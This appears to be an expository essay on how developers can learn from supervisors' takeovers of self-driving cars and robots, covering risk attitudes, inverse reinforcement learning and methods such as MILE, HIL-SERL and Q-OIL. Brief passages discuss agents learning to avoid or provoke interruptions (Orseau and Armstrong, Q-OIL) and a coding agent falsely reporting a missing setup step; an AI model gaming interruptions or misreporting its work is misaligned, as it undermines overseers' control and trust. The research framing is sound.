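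The lead of 2,900 points is therefore more than four standard deviations. Turning falls behind only if at least 24 of the turns end in a collision. Ten would be typical, and the chance of 24 or more is about 1 in 9,000.

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described a similar choice. He had offered colleagues at lunch a coin-toss bet to win $200 or lose $100. One refused, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would take 100 such bets. Over 100 tosses, the chance of losing money is about 1 in 2,300.

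Samuelson thought that the colleague was reasoning badly. Suppose someone would refuse the single bet at any level of wealth that the series could lead to. After 99 bets, that person would want to refuse the last one, so 100 bets are no better for them than 99. The same argument then rules out the 99th bet, and each earlier one in turn, until none are left. The proof assumes that the person maximises expected utility, which is the average value to them of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Samuelson warned that the proof fails if the person would accept the single bet at some of those levels of wealth.

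The proof doesn't apply to a supervisor who averages the worst 4% of cases, because that rule doesn't maximise expected utility. Such a supervisor can refuse one turn and accept a thousand. But Samuelson was right that repetition doesn't make the possible loss smaller. An insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles the most it could lose. Its owners become safer only if they divide the risk among more people. Similarly, Samuelson wrote that the colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $1 against $2.

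Thoma avoids the charge of inconsistency by pointing out that two different parties make the two choices. A driver or rescue worker faces a dangerous decision perhaps once in a lifetime, and can reasonably be cautious. A designer or regulator makes thousands of such decisions at once. Thoma's "moral proxy problem" is the question of which of them an artificial agent acts for.

In one of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. Thoma thinks that many people would stay in lane to rule out two deaths, and she finds this neither irrational nor immoral. Over 100,000 independent cases, staying in lane would kill 300 people on average, and changing lanes would kill 200. The chance that changing lanes would kill more than 250 is about 0.7%. She argues that the cautious rule of staying in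 lane therefore looks unreasonable for a designer.

Thoma does not conclude that the designer's view should always take priority. Reasonable people disagree about risk, and letting users set their own car's caution would respect that. It also seems unfair to hold users responsible for a choice that makes sense only across a whole fleet. But designers do make that large-scale choice, and to copy each user's caution they would have to ignore its foreseeable results. Thoma argues that a developer must pick either the user's or the designer's framing before choosing a design, because the two can call for different behaviour. A paid supervisor of somebody else's car is neither its user nor its designer, so the supervisor's own attitude to risk is an odd default for the agent.

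### What a large total can hide

The fleet-wide total in the lane example compares deaths with deaths, but at the junction it compares time saved with injuries. The 990 successful turns each gain 5 points over waiting, or 4,950 in all, and the ten collisions each lose 205, or 2,050 in all. By this reward, 41 shorter waits offset one collision, but an injured motorcyclist can fairly object that the time saved went to other people.

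Repeating the turn doesn't answer this, because although it makes the total more predictable, it also makes at least one collision practically certain. The fleet's owners can divide the risk of repair bills among themselves, as Samuelson's remedy suggests, but they can't share a broken leg. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, notes that many moral theories judge such activities by the size of the risk that each individual imposes. Such a theory might permit every turn but leave open whether a company may run a programme that it knows will hurt ten people.

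Clatterbuck and colleagues quote a test from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, under which a risk is acceptable only if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. The risk to passengers who also spend time in queues behind hesitant cars might pass this test, because they get some benefit in return, but the risk to a pedestrian who never uses the cars might not. If hesitant cars also cause rear-end collisions, the comparison should include those collisions, which makes it more like Thoma's lane example. Otherwise, a person who rejects trading 41 waits for one collision is disputing the −200 in the reward, and arguments about scale can't settle that dispute.

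The other weakness is independence, which Thoma assumes in her examples. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the software has a flaw that gives every turn a 10% chance of a collision, and that otherwise no turn ends in one. The chance for a single turn is still 1% and its value is still 7.9, but the totals over 1,000 turns are very different:

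| | Independent errors | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average total from turning | 7,900 | 7,900 |
| Standard deviation | about 660 | about 6,300 |
| Chance of doing worse than waiting | about 0.01% | about 10% |
| Average of the worst 4% of totals | more than 6,000 | below −11,000 |

With a shared flaw, a designer who cared about the worst 4% of totals would keep the whole fleet waiting, just as the supervisor keeps the single car waiting. Testing would help, but adding more turns wouldn't, because they would all have the same flaw. If the flaw is present, the chance of completing 50 trial turns without a collision is about 0.5%, so a developer who runs these trials first, ideally in simulation, will nearly always find the flaw before the other 950 turns.

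The argument from scale is therefore strongest where failures cost money, one organisation pays for them, and the failures are largely independent of each other. A company whose robots pack phones should want the robots to be risk-neutral about dropping one, however its operators feel about that risk. For a self-driving car turning across traffic, the argument supports removing caution only after the developer has checked for shared flaws and set a price for injuries that the people at risk could accept.

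### How people want their cars to drive

A developer who decides to defer to passengers might copy how they drive. Basu, Yang and colleagues tested whether people want that in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2017). In the first session, 15 students drove a 9.6-mile track in a simulator. In the second, they rode as passengers through some of the same situations in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers didn't tell them that their own driving was among the four. To disguise it, they changed the scenery and smoothed out telltale steering jitters. After each situation, the participants rated every style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

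Overall, participants preferred a significantly more defensive driving style than their own. The difference was clear in two of the four test situations, one of which included a left turn on a green light, similar to the example of the car at the junction. In another situation, several participants had driven more defensively than the defensive car, and the average choice was bolder than their own driving.

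The participants didn't know that they were choosing a driving style different from their own. In each situation, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, yet 46% to 67% failed to identify their own. One passenger complained that the car left more room than they would have, although it was replaying their own driving.

The study was small, and its mostly young drivers used a simulator that didn't move, so they couldn't feel braking or turns. The main statistical test also treated each person's choices in the four situations as if they came from different people, so the result is less certain than it looks. And participants rated similarity and preference together, so some may have assumed that a style they liked must be theirs. Even so, the study is a good reason not to take a person's driving, or their description of it, as a measure of how they want to be driven.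 It also supports the view that some caution is a real preference of passengers, though it doesn't show what people outside the car would prefer.

### A driving function that learns each driver's wishes

Takeovers are another possible guide, because people make them while the car is driving. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tried this with a Porsche assistance function that controls speed but not steering. When a driver presses a pedal, the adaptive version records the speed they chose. On the assumption that people react late, it shifts the speed change up to three seconds earlier. It then averages the driver's speed with its own, because people tend to overreact, and uses the smoothed result on the next drive.

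The researchers recruited 43 regular users of driver assistance from within one company. Each drove a 4.5-kilometre rural road in a moving simulator with the ordinary function and then the adaptive one. Average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, and 34 of the 43 drivers rated the adaptive version higher. The share of driving time with an intervention fell from 55% to 23%.

Everyone tried the adaptive version second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Some drivers were still dissatisfied because the function learned from their accidental interventions as well as their deliberate ones, and they found this hard to undo. Others were confused when the car drove at a speed that didn't match the one on the display.

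The method would quickly teach the function a nervous driver's caution. Suppose the function takes a bend at 80 km/h and the driver always brakes to 60. Leaving aside the smoothing and the shift in time, the function would plan for 70, 65 and 62.5 km/h on the next three drives, taking on seven-eighths of the driver's caution. The interventions would then become smaller or stop, which would look like success. An impatient driver could also teach it to go faster than it should. Schwager and colleagues measured satisfaction and interventions, and neither shows whether the new speeds were safer or how they affected other road users.

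Personalising caution works when the person who wants it also bears most of its drawbacks. An owner who dislikes fast bends can have a slower car if the road behind is empty, and a passenger whose unease at a turn is worth more than 2.9 points gains from waiting. It doesn't help people stuck behind the slower car, or a motorcyclist who meets a bold owner's car. For such cases, Clatterbuck and colleagues describe "deference with guardrails", in which the agent follows its user's attitude to risk but the developer excludes unreasonable ones. In a robotaxi fleet, adapting each car to takeovers would personalise it to a supervisor who may never ride in it.

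### What to keep, replace or remove

A developer can keep a cautious takeover in the training data, replace it with an explicit rule or reward, or remove it. Removing it properly also means restoring the interrupted action from a replay where possible. The developer can take each group of similar takeovers through these questions in order:

1. Was the takeover needed under the present reward? If so, or if nobody can tell, keep it.
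2. Do the people exposed to the harm reject the price that the reward puts on it? If so, replace the caution with a larger penalty for that harm, and sort the takeovers again.
3. Was the agent still unproven in this kind of situation? If so, replace the caution with a temporary limit, say in advance what evidence will lift it, and remove the old takeovers when it lifts.
4. Does a passenger or owner want a gentler ride? If so, replace the caution with a comfort term in the reward or a personal setting, within limits that protect everyone else.
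5. Did the supervisor misjudge the odds? If so, remove the takeover and show the supervisor the agent's record.
6. Did the supervisor fear blame, or dislike a risk that falls on other people who accept it? If so, remove the takeover. In the case of blame, also change how the employer treats missed and needless takeovers before collecting more.

Answering the last two questions requires an estimate of the supervisor's beliefs and attitude to risk, separate from the task objective. Until the developer has this estimate, the developer should exclude takeovers that reach question 5 from training but leave the supervisor free to make them.

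## Estimating the supervisor's attitude to risk separately from the task objective

To decide whether a cautious takeover belongs in training, a developer needs to know why the supervisor stopped the car. The takeover shows only that the supervisor preferred waiting. That preference depends on how bad they think a collision would be, how likely they think it is, and how much weight they give to a small chance of disaster. Different combinations of these can produce the same takeover.

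### Three supervisors who make the same takeover

Suppose three supervisors watch the car at the junction, where turning carries a 1% chance of a collision and waiting is worth 5:

- Supervisor A judges by averages but thinks a collision costs 800 points, when the reward puts it at 200.
- Supervisor B accepts the 200 and knows the odds, but judges by the worst 4% of cases.
- Supervisor C accepts the 200 and judges by averages, but believes the risk is four times its true size.

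All three stop the turn. The developer then shows them a gap where the true risk is only 0.1%, and afterwards the original gap again, this time with the true risk on the screen. The table gives each supervisor's score for turning, which they compare with 5 for waiting:

| Situation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% risk | 1.9, stops | −42.5, stops | 1.6, stops |
| 0.1% risk | 9.19, allows | 4.75, stops | 9.16, allows |
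| 1% risk, true figure shown | 1.9, stops | −42.5, stops | 7.9, allows |

At a true risk of 0.1%, C believes the risk is 0.4%, so turning scores 0.996 × 10 − 0.004 × 200 = 9.16. For B, the worst 4% of cases now consist of collisions (0.1% of all cases) and successes (3.9%), which gives (0.1 × (−200) + 3.9 × 10) / 4 = 4.75. The second situation therefore distinguishes B from the other two, and the third distinguishes C from A if C believes the figure on the screen. The developer also has to know the true risk, for example from repeated replays.

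B's score of 4.75 is so close to 5 that a real person would probably stop some of these turns and allow others. A gap with a 0.5% risk is a better test because A scores it 5.95 and C scores it 5.8, but B scores it −16.25.

The test works only because the developer knows in advance that there are three types of supervisor. B could equally be described as a person who judges by averages and thinks that a collision loses 5,240 points. For any risk p up to 4%, turning scores 10 − 5,250p under both descriptions, so the developer could not tell which is right from any number of gaps like these.

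A choice with an uncertain reward but no chance of a collision would separate a dislike of risk from a heavy penalty on collisions, because only the dislike of risk would affect it. For example, a car might choose between a main road, worth a sure 6 points, and a side street, worth 10 points nine times in ten and 0 when a delivery van blocks it. A supervisor who judges by averages scores the side street 9 and lets the car take it, however heavily they penalize collisions. Supervisor B judges by the worst 4% of cases, in which the van always blocks the side street, and so steers the car back to the main road.

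Fear of blame can have the same effect on decisions as A's high figure. A supervisor who accepts the 200, but expects the blame for a missed takeover to be as bad as losing another 600 points, will make the same decisions as A at every gap. The developer could distinguish the two by repeating the test in a setting where nobody reviews the supervisor's decisions.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle the matter

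Inverse reinforcement learning is the usual way to infer goals from behaviour. Given a record of what someone did, it looks for a reward that would explain it, normally assuming that the person acts optimally apart from random errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption.

They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward into a policy and contains everything about how the person decides, including their biases, mistaken beliefs and attitude to risk. An observer sees only the resulting policy:

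π = p(R)

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward.

A supervisor who brakes whenever the car turns may have no goals and simply be reacting to the turn. They may also enjoy braking and be good at getting what they enjoy, or they might hate braking and always choose whatever they hate most. Similarly, a supervisor who wants collisions but is perfectly incompetent at causing them behaves just like one who wants to avoid collisions and is competent at it.

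Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out these silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The silly explanations are among the simplest by this measure, because a short program can build each of them from the policy. The explanation with both the planner and the reward reversed is about as short as the original. A realistic account of a person has to be longer, since it must include details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

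The proofs about the silly explanations hold for any programming language in which a few basic operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, but they support this only with informal arguments.

More data doesn't help, since their proof already assumes the observer knows the person's policy perfectly. This is worse than the usual ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even when the observer knows how an expert decides, behaviour fixes the reward only up to a "state-dependent potential". For example, a reward that gives a car points for entering a junction and takes them back when it leaves can produce the same driving as one that does neither. Watching the expert in other environments helps with this usual ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement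 Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that, if the environments differ enough in how actions lead to new situations, what an observer learns will carry over to a new environment even if the reward isn't fully identified.

The possible error is also large when the planner is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, for any policy an agent adopts, some reward that fits the person's behaviour makes the agent's loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

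Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree about each other's motives, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from watching behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, along with enough data, would be sufficient. The test of the three supervisors relied on some of these assumptions, including that nobody wants a collision.

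A developer can assume that supervisors value outcomes as the task reward does. This strong assumption greatly narrows the possibilities, but it misdescribes any supervisor who values outcomes differently. Suppose the developer takes the 200 as given and assumes that everyone knows the odds. A stops turns when the risk is above 0.62%, and so looks like someone who judges by the worst 26% of cases, while C seems to judge by the worst 25%. The developer would call both risk-averse, although neither dislikes risk as such.

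### Inferring a risk envelope from driving

Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, assume that a person judges uncertain costs by a coherent risk measure. This is any measure that satisfies four conditions:

- If one option costs no more than another whatever happens, the measure rates it as no riskier.
- Adding a fixed cost raises the measured risk by that amount.
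- Doubling every cost doubles the measured risk.
- Combining two risks never makes the total larger than the sum of the two.

The worst-case average is a coherent risk measure, and so is the plain average. According to a known theorem, every such measure works as if the person had a set of probability distributions in mind and planned for the worst of them:

ρ(Z) = max over q in P of E_q[Z]

Here Z is the uncertain cost, E_q is its average when the probabilities are q, and P is the set of probability distributions, which Singh and colleagues call the risk envelope. B's envelope contains every collision probability from 0 to 25%. Planning for 25% gives 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−200) = −42.5, the same score as before. A risk-neutral person's envelope contains only the true probabilities, and the most cautious person's contains every possible distribution.

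Envelopes also cover people who dislike not knowing the odds. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, while another holds 100 in unknown proportions. People prefer to bet on the first urn if red wins $10, and they still prefer it if black wins. No single belief about the second urn explains both choices, but an envelope does, because the person plans for few red balls in one case and few black ones in the other. A supervisor supervising an unfamiliar car is in a similar position because they don't know how often it misjudges a gap.

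If the person's costs are known, the method finds the envelope by elimination:

1. Start with every possible probability distribution.
2. For an observed action, calculate the highest average cost the person could have been planning for if that action was their best choice.
3. Discard every distribution under which the action would have cost more than that.
4. Repeat with the next action.

In a simulated problem with three possible disturbances, the estimate came close to the true envelope after about 20 demonstrations. Singh and colleagues also prove that with unlimited demonstrations the method predicts the person's actions exactly, under technical conditions that include smoothly curved cost functions.

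If the costs are also unknown, each action gives evidence only about the product of the probability the person plans for and the weight they give to a type of cost. That is why B looked the same as someone who assigns a cost of 5,240 to a collision. Singh and colleagues estimate a table of these products, then sum its rows and columns to recover the probabilities and weights. Suppose a person plans for a 25% chance of a collision and gives damage a weight of 0.6 and delay a weight of 0.4. The products are then 0.15 and 0.10 for a collision, and 0.45 and 0.30 for no collision. Summing them by outcome gives the probabilities, 0.25 and 0.75, and summing them by type of cost gives the weights, 0.6 and 0.4.

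Singh and colleagues can't guarantee that an estimated table will have this structure, and suggest checking whether its different solutions agree on the weights. In a simulation with 200 demonstrations, the estimated weights clustered near the true ones. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because the method assumes that people follow a coherent risk measure and care only about the types of cost that the researchers listed.

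### The driving experiment

Singh and colleagues then tested a version of the method that learns both the envelope and the cost weights from continuous driving. Ten people used a steering wheel and pedals in a driving simulator to follow another car as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car randomly chose to carry on (30%), speed up (30%), slow down (30%) or change lanes (10%). The participants knew the four manoeuvres but not the probabilities. Each person practised for about a minute, then drove for one minute to provide training data and another to provide test data.

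The researchers compared their risk-sensitive model with one that assumed risk-neutral drivers and used the true probabilities. The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance between the cars better for all ten participants, reducing the error by 2.6% to 22.0%, or 10.6% on average. For relative speed, the change in error ranged from a 23.1% reduction to a 0.3% increase.

The largest improvements were for participant 2, who stayed about six car lengths behind the leading car. In this person's envelope, the chance of the leading car slowing down ranged from 50% to 85%, when it was really 30%. Participant 4 followed at about three car lengths, and both models predicted that driving about equally well, as we should expect if participant 4 was close to risk-neutral.

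The evidence that attitude to risk matters for prediction is fairly good, because the models were tested on a minute of driving that wasn't in their training data. The evidence about why anyone was cautious is weaker. Nobody told the participants the probabilities, so participant 2 might have believed that the leading car slowed down more than half the time, or known that it didn't and planned for the worst anyway. A driver would have seen about 40 manoeuvres, including roughly 12 slowdowns, by the end of the minute of training data, so a careful observer could have had a rough idea of the odds before the test began. Telling the participants the true figures and repeating the drive would have helped to separate the two explanations, as it did for supervisors A and C.

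The cost weights show this difficulty in real data. For participant 5, the weight on getting too close to the other car was 0.19 in the risk-neutral model and 0.07 in the risk-sensitive model. The risk-neutral model cannot represent caution about uncertainty, so some of that caution seems to have been included in the weight on closeness.

### Choosing the most informative situations

Many demonstrations add little to such an estimate. If a supervisor has already stopped a turn at a 1% risk, for example, seeing them stop another tells the developer little new. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lets the learning system choose which disturbance the person faces next. For each option, the system simulates many possible responses, works out which part of the envelope each would cut, and favours the option whose cuts differ most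 from earlier ones.

In one example with three possible disturbances, the system chose the first with a probability of 51% at step 7, and the person's response trimmed a part of the envelope that random sampling had not reached by step 47. Chen and colleagues report that their method converged faster and more consistently than random sampling. The one-decision version assumes the developer already knows the person's costs.

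At the junction, the same idea would mean following a stop at 1% with a gap at 0.5%. Chen and colleagues point out that a robot's actions can influence what happens around a person, but a car shouldn't create risky gaps in real traffic to learn about its supervisor, so the developer should run this test in simulation.

### Loss aversion and utility

A supervisor may also judge a turn by what they stand to gain or lose compared with waiting. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, build on prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people compare outcomes with a reference point y₀:

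v(y) = k₊ (y − y₀)^ζ₊ for gains, and −k₋ (y₀ − y)^ζ₋ for losses

The ratio of k₋ to k₊ measures how much more losses count than gains, and the exponents control the attitude to risk for gains and for losses. In experiments with one-off decisions, both exponents are typically below 1, so people avoid risk when they could gain and accept it when they could lose.

If waiting is the reference point, turning gains 5 points with a probability of 99% and loses 205 with a probability of 1%. With both exponents set to 1, the supervisor stops the car if losses count more than 4.95 / 2.05 ≈ 2.4 times as much as gains. Loss aversion is therefore another explanation for the same takeover.

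Ratliff and Mazumdar's method repeatedly adjusts the numbers in the formula to make the model's choices more like the person's. They tried it on a simple grid problem and on a model of ride-sharing passengers who respond to price changes. For the passenger model, they built the rewards from a company's data on prices and travel times, so the method had to find only how passengers weigh those rewards. Singh and colleagues object that someone has to choose the form of such a formula beforehand, and that each adjustment requires solving the whole decision problem again, which is slow for large tasks.

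Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, also take the reward as known, but model the attitude to risk more flexibly. They assume that the person maximises the average of a utility U, which depends on the total reward collected by the end. The person is risk-neutral if U is a straight line and risk-averse if U flattens as the total rises.

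Because U applies to the total, a person's choice can depend on what they have already earned. Someone with €1,000 might pass up a sure €50 for a chance at €150, but take the €50 if they had nothing. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 people, recruited from their lab, what they would do at each point of a small five-step problem. Ten changed their choice depending on how much they had collected. Most earlier methods rule this out because they assume people look only at the present situation.

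Lazzati and Metelli show that observing behaviour in one environment usually isn't enough to determine U. At the junction, set U(−200) = 0 and U(10) = 1, and call the utility of waiting u. Turning at risk p has an average utility of 1 − p, so the supervisor stops the car whenever u is above 1 − p. A takeover at a 1% risk shows only that u is above 0.99, compared with 0.976 for someone who is risk-neutral. Supervisors with u = 0.992 and u = 0.998 would both stop that turn, but only the second would stop a turn at a 0.5% risk. A developer who guessed u from the takeover at 1% could easily predict the wrong behaviour at 0.5%.

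Lazzati and Metelli prove that demonstrations from all possible environments together would determine U exactly. Nobody can collect all of those, but each new environment may narrow the range of possible utilities. They avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's objection by assuming that the reward is known and that the person maximises average utility. If supervisor A took the test, their method would fit A's 800-point collision by bending U downwards at −200, and A would appear to dislike risk. Lazzati and Metelli leave learning the reward and the utility together for later work.

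### What MILE learns from takeovers

The methods so far learn from people who are in control, whereas Korkmaz and Bıyık's MILE learns from people who watch a robot and sometimes take over. It needs no task reward. Its takeover rule, described earlier, compares the value of the action the supervisor has in mind with that of the action they expect from the robot. MILE also assumes that the supervisor chooses their own action from a policy π_h(a | s) proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), which favours actions with a higher value.

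With this kind of policy, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. Korkmaz and Bıyık can therefore remove Q from the model:

P(takeover in s) = average over a from π_h of Φ(ln π_h(a | s) − E[ln π_h(a′ | s)] − c)

Here a′ is the action the supervisor expects from the robot, and Φ and c are still the smooth curve and the effort of stepping in. MILE trains one neural network to represent the supervisor's policy and another to represent what the supervisor expects the robot to do. Half of the training loss measures how well these networks predict whether the supervisor takes over at each moment, and the other half measures how well the policy copies the corrections. After training, the robot uses only the policy network.

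MILE learns quickly from little data. With it, a real robot arm put an eight-sided block through a matching hole with 80% success after four rounds of three runs each, while three imitation methods barely improved. In a study with ten people, MILE predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network did.

The network that represents the supervisor's preferences is also the robot's policy, so it doesn't separate caution from the objective. A supervisor who stops the robot from turning because they feel uneasy looks the same as one who prefers to wait.

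The effort term c can also hide caution. Korkmaz and Bıyık set it by hand for each task, and in their simulations they tuned it to keep interventions below 30%. Suppose a supervisor expects the car to turn and stops half of the turns. If the developer sets c to 0, the takeover model fits a supervisor whose own policy waits half the time. If c is 1, it fits one who waits about 78% of the time, because a supervisor who steps in despite the effort must care more about waiting. The car would learn to turn at 50% or 22% of gaps from the same takeovers, depending on the developer's choice of c. Copying the corrections would lower both figures.

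A developer who knows the task's values could keep them fixed and fit c instead. If A follows the smooth curve and finds stepping in effortless, A stops 99.9% of turns at a 1% risk. To match that figure with the task's own values, the developer has to set c to −6, as though A enjoyed stepping in. The fitted model then predicts that A will stop 89% of turns at a 0.1% risk, but A would allow practically all of them. Fitting c can make the modelled supervisor more ready to take over, but a single number can't capture how that readiness changes with the risk.

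The methods differ in what they assume about the reward:

| Method | What it takes as the reward | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, single decisions | known costs, or weights to be learned | risk envelope |
| Singh and colleagues, driving experiment | weights to be learned, for a chosen list of costs | risk envelope |
| Chen and colleagues, single decisions | known costs | risk envelope |
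| Ratliff and Mazumdar, ride-sharing | rewards built from company data | weighting of gains and losses |
| Lazzati and Metelli | known reward | utility of the total reward |
| Korkmaz and Bıyık | none | supervisor's policy and expectations |

### When takeovers are the only data

A takeover reveals less about a person's attitude to risk than driving does, because it is closer to a yes-or-no answer, while a driver also chooses things like how hard to brake and how much room to leave. If the developer knows the reward, and the supervisor knows the odds and judges a turn by its worst share α of cases, then stopping a turn at risk p shows that α is below 42p, and allowing it shows that α is at least 42p. A supervisor who stops turns at a 0.5% risk and allows them at 0.25% has an α between 10.5% and 21%. To narrow that range, the developer has to show the supervisor more gaps, with risks between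 those two. People also make mistakes, so the developer should show each gap several times. If a supervisor responds out of character one time in twenty, the majority of three responses is right about 99% of the time.

An allowed turn does not necessarily mean that the supervisor was content with it. They may have been distracted or slow to react, or they may have expected the car to wait. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that supervisors have an accurate idea of what the robot will do, and list this as a limitation. A supervisor who wrongly expects the car to swing wide may stop a turn they would have liked.

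The timing of takeovers can also mislead. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) studied when people correct a robot arm and found that several features of its motion, such as how directly it moved, predicted the timing better than a single measure of how good its behaviour was. Many participants waited until the end of the task to step in. A method that explains every takeover by value and risk would wrongly infer that these participants were tolerant of risk. It would also misinterpret the behaviour of the people Teegavarapu and colleagues studied, who mostly intervened when progress stalled.

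The data can also run out, because the informative gaps are those near the supervisor's limit, and an agent that has learned to avoid them will no longer produce any. The developer then sees few takeovers and can't tell whether the supervisor tolerates more risk or the agent is too cautious.

Recent work deals with parts of this problem. MILE and *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* model when people step in, but use the result to find a policy or a goal. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) instead examines how much a supervisor should check an agent's work and when they should take over or hand back control. Its example is a coding agent that tries to read a file from the wrong location and later reports that a setup step is missing when it isn't. This helps establish what a good supervisor would do, but it doesn't reveal a real supervisor's attitude to risk.

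*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) makes the supervisor's attitude to risk a setting. Its small model reviews each action a software agent proposes and decides whether to carry it out, ask the user or refuse. Adjusting one threshold makes the model more or less cautious without retraining. The training data also includes descriptions of users' risk preferences, so the right decision about the same action can differ between users. This keeps the caution separate from the agent's policy, but someone still has to choose the threshold or describe the user's risk preferences.

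None of these methods estimates a supervisor's attitude to risk from takeovers alone while keeping it apart from the objective. For now, a developer would do better to test supervisors directly than to rely on the log. Such a test could combine the situations from the worked example:

1. Show simulated turns with different known risks, without giving the figures, and record which ones the supervisor stops.
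2. Repeat the turns with the true risks on the screen. Takeovers that disappear probably came from misjudging the odds.
3. Add uncertain choices in which nobody can get hurt, like the side street. Caution here points to a general dislike of risk.
4. If the supervisor is cautious only about collisions, ask what they think a collision costs and whether they expect to be blamed for one.

The main weakness of this test is that it takes place in a simulator. A supervisor who knows that no one can get hurt may allow turns they would stop on the road, and the developer would then underestimate their caution. To measure this difference, the developer could use replays to estimate the risk of gaps in real traffic, then compare the same supervisor's takeovers at those gaps with the simulator results.

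## Training on a separate measure of task success

Since no method can yet reliably infer a supervisor's attitude to risk from takeovers, a developer may prefer an approach that doesn't depend on it. The developer scores the task separately, for instance by giving the agent 1 point whenever it finishes, and trains it on that score. Supervisors can still take over, but their takeovers only guide or limit what the agent tries during training. A needless takeover then deprives the agent of some experience but doesn't change its goal.

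### A task reward with a person standing by

HIL-SERL, the system behind *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trains robot arms this way on jobs such as inserting memory cards:

1. An operator steers the arm to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier trained on them supplies the reward, which is positive when the task is complete and zero otherwise.
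2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The arm practises, and the operator takes over when it gets stuck or is heading for a state it can't recover from.
4. The system stores corrections both with the demonstrations and with the robot's own experience, and draws equally from the two pools to update its value estimate and policy.

The learning algorithm is "off-policy", which means that it can learn the value of one way of acting from data that another way of acting produced. The difference from an on-policy algorithm lies in how each one values an action:

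off-policy: reward + γ × Q(next situation, action the agent would choose)

on-policy: reward + γ × Q(next situation, action that actually followed)

Suppose an uneasy supervisor at the junction brakes midway through half the turns, leaving the car blocking a lane, an outcome worth only 1 point. If we ignore the discount, an on-policy algorithm values starting the turn at 0.5 × 7.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.45. That is below the 5 points for waiting, so the car learns to wait. An off-policy algorithm assumes that the car would have finished the turn, so it values starting the turn at 7.9.

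*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) uses this property to prove that Q-learning, a standard off-policy algorithm, need not learn to avoid or seek interruptions. Sarsa, its on-policy counterpart, must be modified for the same result to hold. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, lists both Sarsa and policy gradient methods as lacking this protection. The off-policy figure is right for a car that will later drive without this supervisor, but if the same person will keep braking halfway through turns, 4.45 is accurate and the car should wait.

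HIL-SERL reached a 100% success rate on every task, usually after 1 to 2.5 hours of training, while the policies trained by imitation averaged 49.7%. It still depended on corrections. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, it succeeded in 48% of attempts at the memory card task and none at the car dashboard task, although it learned to flip an object in a pan perfectly. The paper also warns against long takeovers that end in success, because they make the system overestimate values early in training.

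### How Q-OIL uses a correction

Having found that people's corrections are often poor, Teegavarapu and colleagues designed Q-OIL to treat each one as a suggestion about where to explore:

1. The agent acts and the supervisor takes over at will. The system stores every step with its task reward, plus a small bonus b if the supervisor was in control.
2. It trains a task estimate of value from the task reward alone.
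3. It trains an optimistic estimate that also includes the bonus.
4. It moves the policy towards actions that the optimistic estimate rates highly, and adds a mild push to copy the corrections.

The two estimates learn from these targets, where s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action that the current policy would choose there:

task estimate: r + γ × Q_task(s′, a′)

optimistic estimate: r + bonus + γ × Q_task(s′, a′)

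Both use the task estimate for everything after the present action, so a bonus raises the score of the corrected action but not of earlier ones. With a single estimate, the bonus would spread backwards to the moments before the takeover, when the robot was getting into trouble, and the agent could learn to provoke takeovers. In most of the experiments, b was 0.025, success earned 1 and γ was 0.99. Over a correction of 20 steps, a single estimate could accumulate bonuses worth 0.46, nearly half the reward for success. If b were 0.1, they could reach 1.8, more than the reward for success.

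Teegavarapu and colleagues show the effect on a 20-by-20 grid where an agent must reach a goal. With one estimate, the bonus inflated the value of every square the agent had visited and the agent got stuck, but with two it reached the goal efficiently. On simulated arms, Q-OIL worked about equally well for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while a version with one estimate got worse as the bonus grew.

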